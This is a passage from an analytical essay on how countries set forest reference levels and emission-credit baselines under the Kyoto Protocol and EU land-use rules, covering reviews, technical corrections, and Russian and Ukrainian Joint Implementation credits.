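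Australia obtained the other late insertion. Under Article 3.7, a country whose land use and forests were a net source of emissions in 1990 may add its deforestation emissions to its base year, the year against which the treaty measures its target. Australian farmers had cleared a lot of land in 1990, and clearing had since fallen because of the weather and the market. Including the 1990 clearing in the base year would give Australia credit for a decline that had already happened. Australia threatened not to sign without the clause, and the other governments agreed without knowing how large the credit would be. It came to about 90 million tonnes a year in 2008–2012. Australia's official target allowed emissions of 108% of the 1990 level, and Macintosh calculates that the clause made this equivalent to 142% under the accounting that most other countries used.

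The government had also argued for a lenient target on the grounds of cost. A government research agency predicted that returning to 1990 emission levels by 2010 would reduce national expenditure by 2.6%, considerably more than most other developed countries would lose. The agency's studies before the Kyoto conference left out land use, where Australia could cut emissions most cheaply.

The clause still raised Australia's limit in the second period. The UNFCCC's *Annual compilation and accounting report for Annex B Parties* (2023), prepared by the UN climate convention's secretariat, gives Australia's base-year emissions as 566.8 million tonnes, including 148.2 million from deforestation. The target for 2013–2020 was 99.5% of that total, or an average of 564 million tonnes a year. This was slightly below the full base-year figure but 35% above the 418.6 million tonnes that came from everything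 except deforestation. In 2020, according to the UNFCCC's country tables, Australia emitted 528 million tonnes from sources other than land use and forests. That was 26% more than those sources emitted in the base year, but still below the average limit. Six European countries also used the clause, but together they added less than 6 million tonnes.

One argument for the clause is that a country that has to count land clearing during the treaty period should also count it in the base year, as it does with coal. However, clearing had already fallen before the negotiators met, so much of the credit rewarded no new effort. Australia was bargaining over the method rather than gaming it, since the other governments accepted the clause, though only under pressure and without the figures. States can try to get a favourable reference level written into the rules before anyone has made an estimate.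 If they succeed, reviewers who later check the estimates will find nothing wrong.

### The caps of 2001

The detailed rules came four years later, when the treaty was close to collapse. The United States had announced its withdrawal in March 2001, and at a conference in Bonn that July, countries that had resisted generous forest credits accepted gross-net accounting for forest management. To limit windfalls, the rules capped each country's claim at 15% of its projected forest removals or 3% of its base-year emissions, whichever was lower.

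Russia, Japan and Canada negotiated exceptions in return for their continued support. Japan's cap was about 48 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, whereas 15% of the removals it reported for 2008 and 2009 would have been about 7 million. The cap was slightly larger than Japan's whole forest sink, so it limited nothing. Russia's cap was 121 million tonnes, while 15% of its actual removals would have been about 76 million. Canada obtained a cap eleven times as high as 15% of its removals, then chose not to count forest management at all.

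Based on data for 2008 and 2009, the 24 countries that counted forest management could expect these credits to meet 53% of their combined reduction target. Japan could meet about 65% of its own target this way. In the first period, states therefore gained more by negotiating the limits than they could have by any choice within them.

The cap created a different problem for countries without an exception. Denmark's managed forests absorbed about 20 million tonnes over the five years, but its cap let it claim only 0.9 million. Iversen and colleagues explain that a country so far above its cap would receive the same credit whether it managed its forests better or worse. It therefore had no reason to improve them, which was a serious argument for a new rule.

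### How projected reference levels worked

For 2013–2020, negotiators required countries to count forest management and replaced the zero benchmark with a reference level that each country proposed. Most countries projected what their forests would absorb if business continued as usual. They could take account of the age of their trees, past emissions and removals, and the forest management they already practised or expected. They could also include the assumed effect of domestic policies if the government had adopted them by December 2009. This cut-off stopped countries from inventing new logging plans to lower their reference levels, but they could still overestimate how fully they would carry out existing ones.

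In the earlier example, the country's forests absorb 30 million tonnes a year because new growth takes up 100 million tonnes and harvesting removes 70 million. In 2009, the government approved a plan for wood-burning power stations, and officials now project that harvesting will rise to 85 million. They submit a reference level of 15 million, the sink that would remain. If nobody builds the power stations, harvesting stays at 70 million, the sink stays at 30 million, and the country collects credits for 15 million tonnes a year even though its forestry has not changed.

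If the power stations do open and harvesting rises to 85 million, the sink falls to 15 million tonnes, as projected. The country receives neither credits nor debits, but 15 million tonnes more carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere each year. Those emissions do not appear in the energy accounts either. To avoid double counting, countries following the IPCC's guidance record the carbon from burning wood as a loss from the forest, and the reference level already includes that loss. Grassi and colleagues warn that in the extreme case the EU could have lost a sink of up to 380 million tonnes a year without any of it showing in the accounts.

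Only harvesting above 85 million tonnes would produce debits. The rules capped credits at 3.5% of a country's base-year emissions but did not cap debits. Supporters could say this protected the atmosphere, since a country that harvested too much would be debited in full, but it also gave officials a strong reason to project a high harvest. A country whose projection was too low faced an unlimited debit, while one whose projection was too high earned credits up to the cap. Even an official who did not want unearned credits might add a few million tonnes for safety.

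### What the states proposed

The reference levels that developed countries submitted in 2011 added up to a sink of 252 million tonnes a year. The same countries' forests had absorbed an average of 1,166 million tonnes a year from 1990 to 2009, so the reference levels implied that the sink would shrink by about four fifths, even though most countries' sinks had been growing or holding steady. (Both totals exclude Canada, which calculated its level differently.) If forests had kept absorbing carbon at their historical rate, the countries would have earned credits for 919 million tonnes a year, or 7.7% of their base-year emissions.

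Russia accounts for nearly two thirds of this gap. Its forests had absorbed an average of 488 million tonnes a year, and it proposed a reference level of 94.7 million tonnes of net emissions, a difference of 583 million tonnes. Japan's forests had absorbed 87 million tonnes a year, and it proposed a reference level of zero.

Russia and Japan could get these results without exaggerating their projected harvests. Russia chose 1990 as its benchmark, as did Norway and Ukraine, and Japan kept the gross-net rule of the first period. The guidance for setting the levels was vague enough to permit this. The small island state of Tuvalu objected, in a submission that Macintosh quotes, that "Parties are about to select their own methodology and set of assumptions." Russia and Japan made their choices openly, and anyone could see the effect in past inventories. An exaggerated harvest projection is harder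 to recognize because it uses the same method as one made in good faith.

The 919 million tonnes also overstate what countries could have claimed. The estimate predates the 3.5% cap, which would have cut Russia's share from 583 million tonnes to about 117 million. More importantly, according to the UNFCCC, Russia, Japan and New Zealand took on no emission limits for 2013–2020, so they had no target to apply the credits to. Those three countries account for about 680 million of the 919 million tonnes. The remaining 239 million, mostly in Europe and Australia, is a better measure of what countries could have claimed.

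Among the European countries that used projections, Germany's reference level was 4% of its average historical sink and Italy's was 25%, while France and Spain proposed sinks slightly larger than their historical averages. These differences do not show who was exaggerating. German foresters had replanted heavily in the first half of the twentieth century, and by 1990 those trees were reaching the age at which growth slows and harvesting begins. A careful German forecaster with no interest in credits would still have projected a smaller sink, but it is much less certain that they would have projected a fall of 96%.

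### What happened to the harvest, and to the credits

Grassi and colleagues found that the EU harvested about 45 million cubic metres less wood a year in 2013–2016 than its governments had projected. The forests therefore absorbed more carbon than the reference levels assumed, and the difference amounted to 110–120 million tonnes of credits a year.

To find out how much of this credit the countries had earned, the researchers modelled what would have happened if foresters had continued the practices of 2000–2009. They concluded that most of the credits reflected projected harvest increases that never took place, rather than changes in management. The result is preliminary, since it covers only half of the eight-year period, and it depends on a model with uncertain data on forest age. But the gap between projected and actual harvests does not depend on the model.

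The cap reduced the credits to 70–80 million tonnes a year, about 1.3% of the EU's 1990 emissions. It had an effect only because it applied to each country separately. Austria, for instance, could add no more than 22 million tonnes to its emission allowance over the whole period. A single cap for the whole EU, at 3.5% of base-year emissions, would have been about 200 million tonnes a year, which is more than the credits available. The cap was a crude safeguard because it treated a country that had improved its forests the same as one that had merely projected badly. Still, it removed about a third of the credits without requiring anyone to prove that a projection was wrong.

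Forest credits mattered less in the final accounts than these figures suggest. The EU, its member states, the United Kingdom and Iceland had a joint limit of 37.6 billion tonnes for 2013–2020 and emitted 33.7 billion, according to the European Commission's *Report on the additional period for fulfilling commitments under the Kyoto Protocol* (2023). They were almost 4 billion tonnes under the limit without counting any forest credits. The UNFCCC's *Final compilation and accounting report for the European Union* (2024) confirmed that they had surrendered enough units to cover their emissions.

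Those units included 172.5 million removal units, the kind that countries issue for carbon absorbed by land. At the rate that Grassi and colleagues estimated, eight years of capped forest credits would have come to 560–640 million tonnes. The countries used less than a third of that amount, even though removal units also cover other activities, such as planting new forests and managing cropland. Only five countries used any, and the table compares their use with the national limits that the UNFCCC lists, which apply to emissions outside the EU's carbon market.

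| Country | Limit, 2013–2020 (million tonnes) | Emissions (million tonnes) | Removal units used (million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2,410.3 | 2,160.4 | 122.9 |
| Portugal | 429.6 | 320.5 | 24.0 |
| Poland | 1,583.9 | 1,591.8 | 16.3 |
| Czechia | 520.5 | 485.4 | 5.0 |
| Iceland | 15.3 | 23.0 | 4.3 |

Italy, Portugal and Czechia had emitted less than their limits and did not need removal units to comply. Poland and Iceland had exceeded theirs, so the units helped them, although they could also have covered the excess by buying spare allowances from a neighbour. The accounts show which units countries used, but not how many their reference levels would have let them issue. They also show that inflated reference levels did not determine whether Europe met its Kyoto target, though officials could not have known this in 2011. Easy credits can also do harm earlier, when governments agree on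 targets, because a country that expects them may offer less ambitious cuts or seem to be making a greater effort than it is.

### The states' defence

European governments had reasonable grounds for expecting their sinks to shrink. Their submissions cited growing demand for timber and old forests that were full of wood and due for felling. Grassi and colleagues broadly agree about the forests. In their model, even with no change in management, the EU harvest in 2021–2030 rises 9% above its 2000–2009 level and the sink shrinks by about 15%. A benchmark fixed at the historical sink would therefore have counted the effects of ageing forests against countries. But harvests rise more slowly in the model than in the Kyoto projections, so ageing explains only part of the increase that governments assumed.

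Many of the harvest plans were also real. The EU adopted a renewable energy directive in 2009, and the national policies that followed encouraged burning wood for fuel. Emissions from burning biomass for energy in the 27 EU countries grew by 160% between 1990 and 2011, according to Iversen and colleagues, so it was reasonable to expect demand to keep growing. A government that had approved new wood-fired plants would have looked careless, or even dishonest, if it had left them out of its projection.

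Grassi and colleagues list an underestimate of the 2009 economic crisis among the likely reasons for the low harvest, along with policies that governments did not carry out. A slump across the whole continent could make many honest forecasts wrong in the same direction. But the recession does not fully excuse the projections. Governments submitted them in 2011, after harvests had fallen sharply in 2008 and 2009, so they knew about the slump and assumed a strong recovery.

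The reference levels were too generous in aggregate, and the rules rewarded countries for making them so. The harvest figures do not show which governments padded their projections and which were just wrong, because a government that planned to cut more wood but did not would have the same record as one that projected a larger harvest it never planned.

### A review that checked consistency

Independent teams of experts, coordinated by the UNFCCC, reviewed the 2011 proposals. They assessed whether each country had given transparent, complete, consistent, comparable and accurate information about how it built its reference level, and whether the calculation matched the description. They could also recommend technical changes.

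Before the reviews began, environmental groups had predicted that this would not be enough. *LULUCF* (ECO, December 2010), an article in the newsletter they publish at climate talks, compared the proposed reference levels with historical averages. It put the EU's uncounted logging emissions at 2.7% of its base-year emissions and Russia's at 5.5%. It called the reference levels unacceptable and said "a review won't fix that".

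A year later, as governments met in Durban to settle the rules, ECO's *LULUCF Reference Levels* (2011) credited the reviewers with finding and correcting technical errors and inconsistencies, and with making the proposals more transparent. But the newsletter called the policy behind the reference levels "deeply, irrevocably flawed" because it let countries increase their emissions from forests without penalty, and because a tonne of reductions in one country no longer equalled a tonne in another. The reviewers had no mandate to consider these problems.

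In the fictional country, reviewers could check nearly everything except the planned harvest, the number that mattered most. They might find that officials had used one figure for forest area in their projection and another in their national inventory, and would ask for a correction. They could also rerun the model and confirm that a harvest of 85 million tonnes leaves a sink of 15 million. But the 85 million came from a government plan, and reviewers had no standing to say that the government would not carry it out. Grassi and colleagues explain that reviewing such an assumption could look like judging national policy, which the review process did not allow.

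Review may even have made that number look more reliable than it was. Readers who learn that independent experts assessed a reference level may assume the experts found its forecast plausible, when the experts only confirmed that the forecast and the arithmetic agree.

Later technical corrections had the same limited purpose. When a country improved its data or methods, it had to adjust its reference level to keep it consistent with the figures it reported. These adjustments could be large. Austria originally projected a sink of 6.5 million tonnes a year, and its correction reduced this to 0.7 million, according to the UNFCCC. Its managed forests absorbed 0.4 million tonnes in 2020, so the correction reduced that year's debit from about 6.1 million tonnes to 0.3 million. Australia's correction, by contrast, made its reference level stricter, changing it from net emissions of 4.7 million tonnes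 to a sink of 9.2 million.

Both corrections may have been proper, since an outdated forest inventory can be wrong in either direction. But they were not designed to remove projected harvests that did not happen. Grassi and colleagues applied the corrections available to them and still found more than 100 million tonnes of credits a year.

Transparency did not directly solve the problem either. Macintosh recommended better auditing and fuller disclosure of methods, models and data, because the complexity of the rules shielded them from scrutiny. Yet by 2011, before the second period began, enough was already public for outsiders to calculate the gap between each country's reference level and its historical sink. Governments adopted the reference levels anyway, though they added the 3.5% cap on credits. Iversen and colleagues report that some countries and campaigners saw the cap as insurance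 against a reference level that was too generous. Public criticism may have helped to limit the damage, but it did not change any country's projection.

Grassi and colleagues proposed that each country document how it had managed its forests in a past period, such as the age at which it felled each species, and project the continuation of those practices as the trees aged. The projection could no longer include the expected effects of future policies or markets. If a new power station led to more logging, the extra emissions would appear in the accounts, and a country that planned a station but never built it would gain no unearned credit. Reviewers could check the claimed practices against records and would not have to judge a government's intentions. The EU adopted rules compatible with this approach from 2021 onwards.

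## The European Union's stricter forest rules and their later corrections

The European Parliament and the member governments adopted Regulation 2018/841 in May 2018. It requires each EU country to offset the emissions it counts from land use with equal removals. For managed forests, a country counts the difference between its reported sink and a reference level, as in the second Kyoto period, but officials now calculate that level much as Grassi and colleagues proposed. They project the sink for 2021–2025 as if the management of 2000–2009 had continued while the trees aged, without assuming new policies or a different timber market.

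The regulation kept the cap on credits at 3.5% of base-year emissions but exempted dead wood and most wood products. It also empowered the European Commission to set the levels itself.

### Two rounds of review

Each government first sent the Commission a national forestry accounting plan, which described its forests, data and model and proposed a level. In April 2019, an expert group spent twelve days assessing the drafts. It included ten specialists who served in a personal capacity, five research institutes and campaign groups, and officials from the member states. Governments were reviewing each other's plans while their own were under review. The group normally decided by consensus.

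In June 2019, the Commission sent recommendations to 27 countries, including the United Kingdom but not Romania, which had not yet submitted a plan. All 27 replied with revised plans, and 23 changed their proposed level. The Commission then checked whether each country had followed the recommendations and met the legal requirements. Where a proposal fell significantly short, the Commission calculated a replacement and discussed it with the government. It withdrew some replacements after receiving more information. The expert group reviewed the results in May 2020, and the Commission adopted the final levels that October.

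The European Commission's *Assessment of the Revised National Forestry Accounting Plans 2021-2025* (2020) lists the proposals at each stage. The Commission recalculated five levels because it judged that they significantly underestimated the sink.

| Country | Draft plan | Revised plan | Adopted level | Added by the recalculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 39.2 | 10.0 | 34.4 | 24.3 |
| Czech Republic | 7.7 | 3.8 | 6.1 | 2.3 |
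| Bulgaria | 5.9 | 3.0 | 5.1 | 2.1 |
| Poland | 29.4 | 27.9 | 28.4 | 0.5 |
| Cyprus | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.03 |

*Sinks in million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year.*

The five changes add up to 29.3 million tonnes a year, and Germany accounts for 83% of that. The adopted levels for all 28 countries come to a sink of 337 million tonnes a year. Without the recalculations, the total would have been about 308 million.

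After the first round of review, the revised proposals were together about 39 million tonnes a year weaker than the drafts. Of the 23 countries that changed their level, ten proposed a larger sink or smaller net emissions and thirteen moved the other way, although Malta did so only because it got a sign wrong. A country could weaken its proposal in good faith, because a draft can be too strict by mistake. Greece, for example, cut its proposed sink from 13.9 million tonnes to 3.0 million and then to 2.3 million, and the Commission accepted the last figure as a proper alignment with the Greek emissions inventory. But if the review had ended with recommendations, it would have produced weaker levels overall than governments first proposed.

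### The Czech and German recalculations

Czech foresters plan some fellings in advance and carry out others, called salvage fellings, mostly because insects have damaged the trees. To describe past practice, Czech officials averaged planned fellings over 2000–2009 but averaged salvage fellings over only 2005–2009, when salvage fellings were highest.

| Average harvest | Million tonnes of carbon a year |
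|---|---|
| Planned fellings, 2000–2009 | 2.228 |
| Salvage fellings, 2005–2009 | 2.276 |
| Total in the Czech plan | 4.504 |
| Actual total, 2000–2009 | 3.952 |

The plan overstated the past harvest by 0.552 million tonnes, or 12.3% of the Czech total. The Commission cut the harvest projected for 2021–2025 by the same percentage, from 4.627 million tonnes to 4.060 million. The trees left standing would hold an extra 0.567 million tonnes of carbon a year and their roots another 0.123 million, while wood products would store 0.053 million less. The net gain of 0.637 million tonnes of carbon, or 2.34 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, raised the level from 3.80 million tonnes to 6.14 million.

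Czech officials could have argued that the later years were a better guide to insect damage in the 2020s. But the regulation had already fixed the period, so the reviewers needed only the felling records and did not have to settle that point or ask about anyone's motives. The Kyoto reviewers could not have made an equivalent correction, because they had to take each government's harvest plans as given.

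Germany had also used a shorter period, 2002–2007, because its model relied on forest surveys from 2002 and 2008. Its forests absorbed an average of 0.43 tonnes of carbon per hectare in those years, compared with 0.71 over the full decade. But the shorter period explains only a small part of the German recalculation. Nearly four fifths of the 24.3 million tonnes came from mineral soils and litter, the layer of dead leaves and needles on the forest floor. The German plan treated them as a source of 3.9 million tonnes a year, whereas the country's inventory showed an average sink of 15.3 million in 2000–2009. The Commission used the inventory figure. If it had accepted the plan, Germany could have gained about 19 million tonnes a year on paper by continuing to report its soils as before. German officials supplied some of the data and calculations for the new level.

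The reviewers did not remove every questionable choice. Slovenia, for example, calculated its past logging intensity by comparing its 2007–2012 harvest with its timber stock in 2000. The Commission warned that such mismatched dates could bias the result, but accepted them as a permissible reading of the regulation. *Forest reference levels under Regulation (EU) 2018/841 for the period 2021-2025*, a technical assessment by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, found that the adopted levels imply a 19% larger harvest than in 2000–2009 because of ageing forests. The independent model of Grassi and colleagues had projected a 9% rise for 2021–2030 under unchanged management. The periods and countries differ somewhat, but the gap suggests that some levels may still have been generous.

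The JRC also found many smaller mismatches between the levels and the national inventories. It considered the levels reliable anyway, because countries would fix the mismatches through technical corrections at the end of the period.

### Why the levels need correcting

A technical correction keeps the reference level comparable with the sink a country reports. For example, a country has a reference level of 30 million tonnes a year, but it starts logging more and its sink falls to 25 million. Scientists then find that the soil has always released 10 million tonnes a year more than they thought.

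| Treatment | Reference level | Reported sink | Debit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old soil method for both figures | 30 | 25 | 5 |
| New method for the reported sink only | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| New method for both figures | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| New method for both, and slower tree growth in the level | 16 | 15 | 1 |

Every row describes the same forest. Better science would triple the country's debit if no correction were made. A proper correction keeps the debit at 5 million tonnes, which is the effect of the extra logging. In the last row, modellers have also replaced the tree growth they originally assumed with a lower figure from recent surveys, which removes most of the debit.

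Scientists at the Natural Resources Institute Finland argue that if targets are adjusted when methods change, countries benefit from producing accurate data and nobody has to think about the "national interest" when choosing a model. This is a strong argument for corrections, because without them a country would have a reason to avoid discoveries about its soils that made its target harder to meet. AI risk estimates would have a similar problem when testers found better ways to bring out a model's abilities, because the new scores would not be comparable with an older reference level.

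Korosuo (2024), in *Technical corrections for the forest reference levels under the LULUCF regulation*, presented national experts with the JRC's draft criteria for which changes count as technical. Under the draft, countries should correct their levels when they change an inventory method, add a missing category such as dead wood, or recalculate historical data, but not because harvests or tree growth differed from the projection, or because policies or markets have changed. In one example, a country with a new way of estimating biomass recalibrates its model but keeps 2010 as the starting year and ignores changes in the forest after that date.

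### Finland and Sweden

Finland's correction could greatly reduce its debit. *Technical corrections to the forest reference levels* (Tuomainen, 2024), a presentation by a Luke researcher, reports that the net sink of Finland's forest land fell from 47.8 million tonnes in 2009 to 4.8 million in 2022. The official reference level is a sink of 29.4 million tonnes a year. Luke's preliminary corrections lowered it to 21.2 million based on the 2023 inventory and to 19.3 million based on the 2024 inventory. If Finland's managed forests and wood products absorbed 10 million tonnes in some year, the later correction would reduce the debit from 19.4 million tonnes to 9.3 million without any change in the forest.

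Much of this may be legitimate. Finland had changed how it estimates emissions from drained peat soils, corrected its statistics on felled and dead trees, and recalculated tree growth. Tuomainen also stressed that the results were preliminary and that Luke had not yet modelled mineral soils for them.

At the same workshop, Soimakallio (2024) of Syke, the Finnish Environment Institute, showed in *Technical corrections to Forest Reference Level* how much such a correction depends on modelling choices. Soimakallio roughly estimated Finland's correction using one set of figures for tree growth and logging and two ways of treating soil emissions, either of which might look reasonable to a reviewer. Extending the 2010–2017 trend weakened the level by 9.9 million tonnes a year, while using the average for those years weakened it by only 1.2 million.

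Soimakallio also compared Finland's 2019 and 2024 inventories for the years 2013–2017. The estimated sink was 7 million tonnes a year smaller in the later inventory, but the gap shrank to 2 million when both used the earlier estimate of tree growth. Most of the difference therefore came from growth, which Soimakallio argued cannot justify a correction. Soimakallio proposed calculating the actual sink of 2021–2025 with both the old and the new methods, then adjusting the level by the difference. Officials could use the result as the correction or to check the remodelled version. This would leave them much less room to choose a convenient model, though they could still dispute which changes are methodological.

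Corrections can also hurt the country that makes them. Sweden's preliminary correction raised its reference level from a sink of 38.7 million tonnes to a sink of 49.6 million, mainly because its inventory now shows much more carbon going into soils, litter and stumps. Lundblad (2025), in *Preliminary technical correction (TC) of the Swedish Forest reference level (FRL)*, compared the corrected level with the reported results for 2021–2023 and found a deficit of 13.9 million tonnes for managed forests.

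Even so, some choices in the Swedish correction favour Sweden. The modellers moved the starting year from 2010 to 2018 and replaced long-term average tree growth with a lower rate from surveys in 2016–2020. These and other updates reduced the projected sink in living trees by 9.9 million tonnes. About a third of that reduction came from replacing a fixed assumption about small trees with measurements, which is a clear improvement. The new starting year and growth rate are harder to reconcile with Korosuo's draft rules, and without them the Swedish deficit would probably be larger.

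### The prime ministers' letter

On 15 September 2025, the prime ministers of Finland and Sweden, Petteri Orpo and Ulf Kristersson, wrote to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen that both countries expected to miss their obligations for 2021–2025 and for 2026–2030 (Governments of Finland and Sweden, 2025). They asked for access to the flexibilities in the regulation and for broader guidance on technical corrections that would address natural variation in growth, natural disturbances, emissions from organic soils, and "the impact of geopolitical changes on harvest intensity".

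Their scientific case has merit. Droughts and pests have slowed tree growth, and no forest policy can reverse the effects of a drought within five years. A reference level that assumes the growth rates of the 2000s therefore treats the effects of bad weather as poor management. The estimates are also unstable. Warsta (2026), in *Metsien hiilinielut ja maankayttosektorin ilmastotavoitteet*, a presentation from the forest sector, cites an estimate by Luke that changes in calculation models removed 17 million tonnes from Finland's land sink. It adds that Sweden's figure has changed by 14 million tonnes from one inventory to the next. A government cannot easily manage a quantity that changes this much when scientists revise their models.

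The reference levels already allow for the changing age of the forests, which the prime ministers also mentioned. Their argument about geopolitics is even weaker. Russia's war against Ukraine raised prices and demand for Nordic wood, and neither government could have foreseen this in 2020. But a harvest that grows because prices have risen is still a change in management, and the regulation is meant to count such changes. Under the Kyoto rules, governments could include the harvest they expected in the reference level. A correction for geopolitics would let them include the actual harvest, an even safer way to avoid a debit.

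Campaigners objected that the letter did not mention increased logging. *EU* (2025), an article by the forest campaign group Fern, called this logging a main cause of the damage and reported that 54 international organisations had signed a letter in reply. Finnish and Swedish groups described the shortfall as a political choice their governments had made against scientific advice.

Luke's later projections mostly support the critics on this point. Luke (2026) expects Finland's forest land to emit about 20 million tonnes a year in 2031–2040 if the annual harvest is 82–84 million cubic metres, and to absorb about 20 million if it is around 60 million. Luke warns of considerable uncertainty in the measurements and models, but a difference of 40 million tonnes is hard to reconcile with the prime ministers' claim that natural variability "drowns the effect of active measures". Their argument about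 cost was stronger, because cutting the harvest by more than a quarter would hurt an industry that supplies almost a fifth of Finland's exports.

Von der Leyen soon gave them some encouragement. According to Fern, she wrote to EU leaders that the land-use rules would become "realistic and feasible", and the leaders welcomed her letter on 24 October.

### The open accounts

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/81* (2026), adopted in January, sets out how the EU will settle the accounts. In 2027, officials will enter each country's reviewed figures in a central registry. A country with a surplus receives units it can transfer to one with a deficit. A country with a deficit can also ask for compensation from a reserve for managed forests, and Finland can claim up to 5 million tonnes more for the whole period. Finland may not use the extra for emissions from forest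 converted to other uses after 2017, or claim more than it needs to reach zero. The registry deducts any remaining deficit from the country's allowances for other sectors, such as transport and heating.

Both the reserve and Finland's extra compensation are available only if the EU as a whole has no deficit. A generous technical correction can therefore help a country twice, by reducing its own debit and by improving the EU total on which the compensation depends. Luke's second preliminary version of Finland's correction would be worth about 50 million tonnes over five years, ten times as much as the extra compensation.

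No country has a final result for 2021–2025 yet. Countries will submit their final corrections in 2027, according to Metsäkeskus (2026), the Finnish Forest Centre. In June 2026, Luke was preparing a new proposal for Finland's reference level, and the agriculture ministry thought it might eliminate the country's deficit. The minister, Sari Essayah, said Finland would then not have to buy carbon sinks from Romania. Palokallio (2026) reported that Luke had taken account of new inventory methods and changes in the climate, the environment and the geopolitical situation. Korosuo's draft rules would exclude at least some of these factors, so the Commission's decision on the proposal will show how firmly it intends to apply the rules.

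Estonia's audit office said in November that the country was off course to meet its 2021–2025 target, but that the outcome depended on refinements to the method and negotiations with the Commission, according to Daily Baltic's *Estonia falls short of first EU land-use climate target* (2026). A change of method has already cut Estonia's estimated gap to its 2030 target from 1.8 million tonnes to about 0.1 million.

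The EU has stopped using forest reference levels for 2026–2030 and will compare each country's reported total with a national target. If a country changes its methods, the registry will adjust that country's emissions budget by the difference between the old and new estimates for 2021–2023. This is close to what Soimakallio proposed, and it removes the need to rerun a forest model. Governments can still lobby for looser targets. Finland has few alternatives, since Syke's *Klimatlagens mål och kompletterande åtgärder för att uppnå dem* (2026) forecasts that no country will have spare units to sell for the 2030 obligations.

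The stricter review worked where the regulation gave reviewers a record to check and gave the Commission the power to replace a figure. Governments could no longer claim credit for logging plans they never carried out. Pressure then shifted to technical corrections, which are in one respect more tempting to manipulate than the original levels. In 2019, officials had to guess how much their forests would absorb in 2021–2025, but by the time they submit their final corrections, they will know almost exactly how large a change they need. Finland's preliminary correction of 10.1 million tonnes a year is already about a third as large as the Commission's five recalculations combined.

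## Emission credits that Russia and Ukraine approved themselves

European governments calculated their own forest reference levels, but under Joint Implementation, another part of the Kyoto Protocol, companies did the calculations and governments approved them. A country with an emission limit could host a project that cut emissions, such as an incinerator for waste gases at a chemical plant, and issue one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent amount of another gas, that the project saved. A buyer in another country with a limit could then use the credit to emit one tonne more. If the project had really saved a tonne, world emissions stayed the same and the cut happened where it was cheapest.

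A project qualified only if it was additional, meaning that it would not have gone ahead without the scheme. Its developers also had to estimate a baseline, the emissions that would have occurred without the project. A higher baseline meant more credits, so developers were tempted to overestimate it, much as governments were tempted to project large timber harvests.

*Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* (Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin, 2015) examined the scheme in depth for the Stockholm Environment Institute. Host countries had issued almost 872 million credits by March 2015. Ukraine issued almost 60% of them and Russia about 30%.

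### Two routes to approval

Under Track 1, the host country wrote its own rules, decided whether a project's emission cuts would have happened anyway, and issued the credits. Under Track 2, a UN body called the Joint Implementation Supervisory Committee set the rules and could review each project. About 97% of credits came through Track 1.

On both routes, developers generally hired and paid an auditor to check their plans and, later, the reductions they claimed. Most Track 1 countries used auditors that the committee had accredited, but it supervised only the auditors' Track 2 work. The buyer's country also had to approve each project. Most projects got this approval from countries that made no real assessment, including Switzerland, Latvia, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom.

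Negotiators had a sensible reason to trust host countries, which had to cancel one of their own emission allowances for each credit they issued. Those allowances together made up a country's Kyoto limit, so if it approved a project that didn't cut emissions, it would have to make up the missing tonnes elsewhere. Leining (2015) explains in *Getting to the root of the problem with ERUs* that negotiators designed Track 2 for hosts that might miss their targets or lack a reliable emissions inventory.

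### Why weak projects cost so little

This safeguard fails when a country has far more allowances than it needs. Suppose two countries each have 100 million allowances, and each issues 5 million credits for a project that does not reduce emissions.

| | Country with a tight limit | Country with a surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions without new measures (million tonnes) | 110 | 60 |
| Allowances left after issuing the credits (million) | 95 | 95 |
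| Cuts needed to meet the limit (million tonnes) | 15 instead of 10 | None |
| Effect on world emissions once buyers use the credits | None | 5 million tonnes more |

The first country has to cut another 5 million tonnes to make up for its mistake, while the second gives up allowances it would never have used.

Russia and Ukraine resembled the second country because their industries had shrunk after the Soviet Union collapsed, while their Kyoto limits stayed near 1990 levels. Ukraine's emissions in 2008–2012 averaged 42% of the 1990 level. Kollmuss and colleagues estimate that by the end of that period Ukraine had more than 2.5 billion spare allowances and Russia about 5.7 billion.

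The two governments could also have sold the allowances directly, but few buyers wanted them. Countries sold only about 450 million of their 13 billion surplus allowances. The European Union's carbon market, the largest in the world, accepted Joint Implementation credits but not national allowances. A government that approved a project could therefore convert surplus allowances into credits that were easy to sell.

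### The 60 sampled projects

Kollmuss and colleagues drew a random sample of 60 out of 642 projects, chosen to represent the host countries, tracks and project types. They found design documents for 54 and judged whether each project's claim to be additional was plausible.

The researchers first checked how long after starting a project its developers had sought approval under the scheme. They rated a delay of up to three years plausible, three to five years questionable, and more than five years implausible, since a company that needed the income would hardly wait that long. They also checked the developers' own evidence, such as calculations that the project would be unprofitable without credits. If both the timing and the evidence were questionable, they rated the claim as not plausible.

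| Claim to be additional | Projects | Share of the sample's credits |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 12 | 14% |
| Questionable | 16 | 12% |
| Not plausible | 26 | 73% |

Many developers chose parameters that favoured their projects. To argue that a project was unprofitable without credits, they compared its expected return with the minimum that an investor would demand. One Russian project had an expected return of 22.7% a year without credits, but its developers set the minimum at 25% and so classed it as unattractive. The sampled projects that gave a figure used an average minimum of 15.8%, compared with 9.3% in the Clean Development Mechanism, a parallel Kyoto scheme for projects in developing countries. With the lower figure, more than half of the projects with enough data could not have been classed as unattractive. The researchers thought the difference was unjustified, because investing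 in Russia or Ukraine was not much riskier than investing in China, India or Brazil.

Developers could also claim credits for reductions made since 2008, before anyone had approved the project. In 2012, host countries approved almost half of all projects, and these produced 71% of the credits. One Ukrainian project went from its first endorsement to issued credits in less than 40 days.

The largest group of projects dealt with Ukrainian heaps of coal waste, which can catch fire by themselves. Most of the developers extracted the leftover coal and claimed credits for preventing fires and for replacing newly mined coal. Each claim might look reasonable alone, but together the claims implied that the projects had produced about 30% of Ukraine's coal, which Kollmuss and colleagues considered highly unrealistic. A reviewer could have noticed the problem by adding up the claims and comparing the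 total with national statistics, without proving that any single developer had exaggerated.

The researchers acknowledge that their ratings relied on public documents and some subjective judgement, and that an early project with thin paperwork could still have been additional. The 73% also depends heavily on 14 large projects, which received 68% of the sample's credits. Late applications are weaker evidence in Russia, because the government approved no projects until 2010. In a separate analysis, the researchers therefore counted only projects that claimed credits for more than four past years, and these still received 62% of Russian credits.

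### The 600 million tonnes

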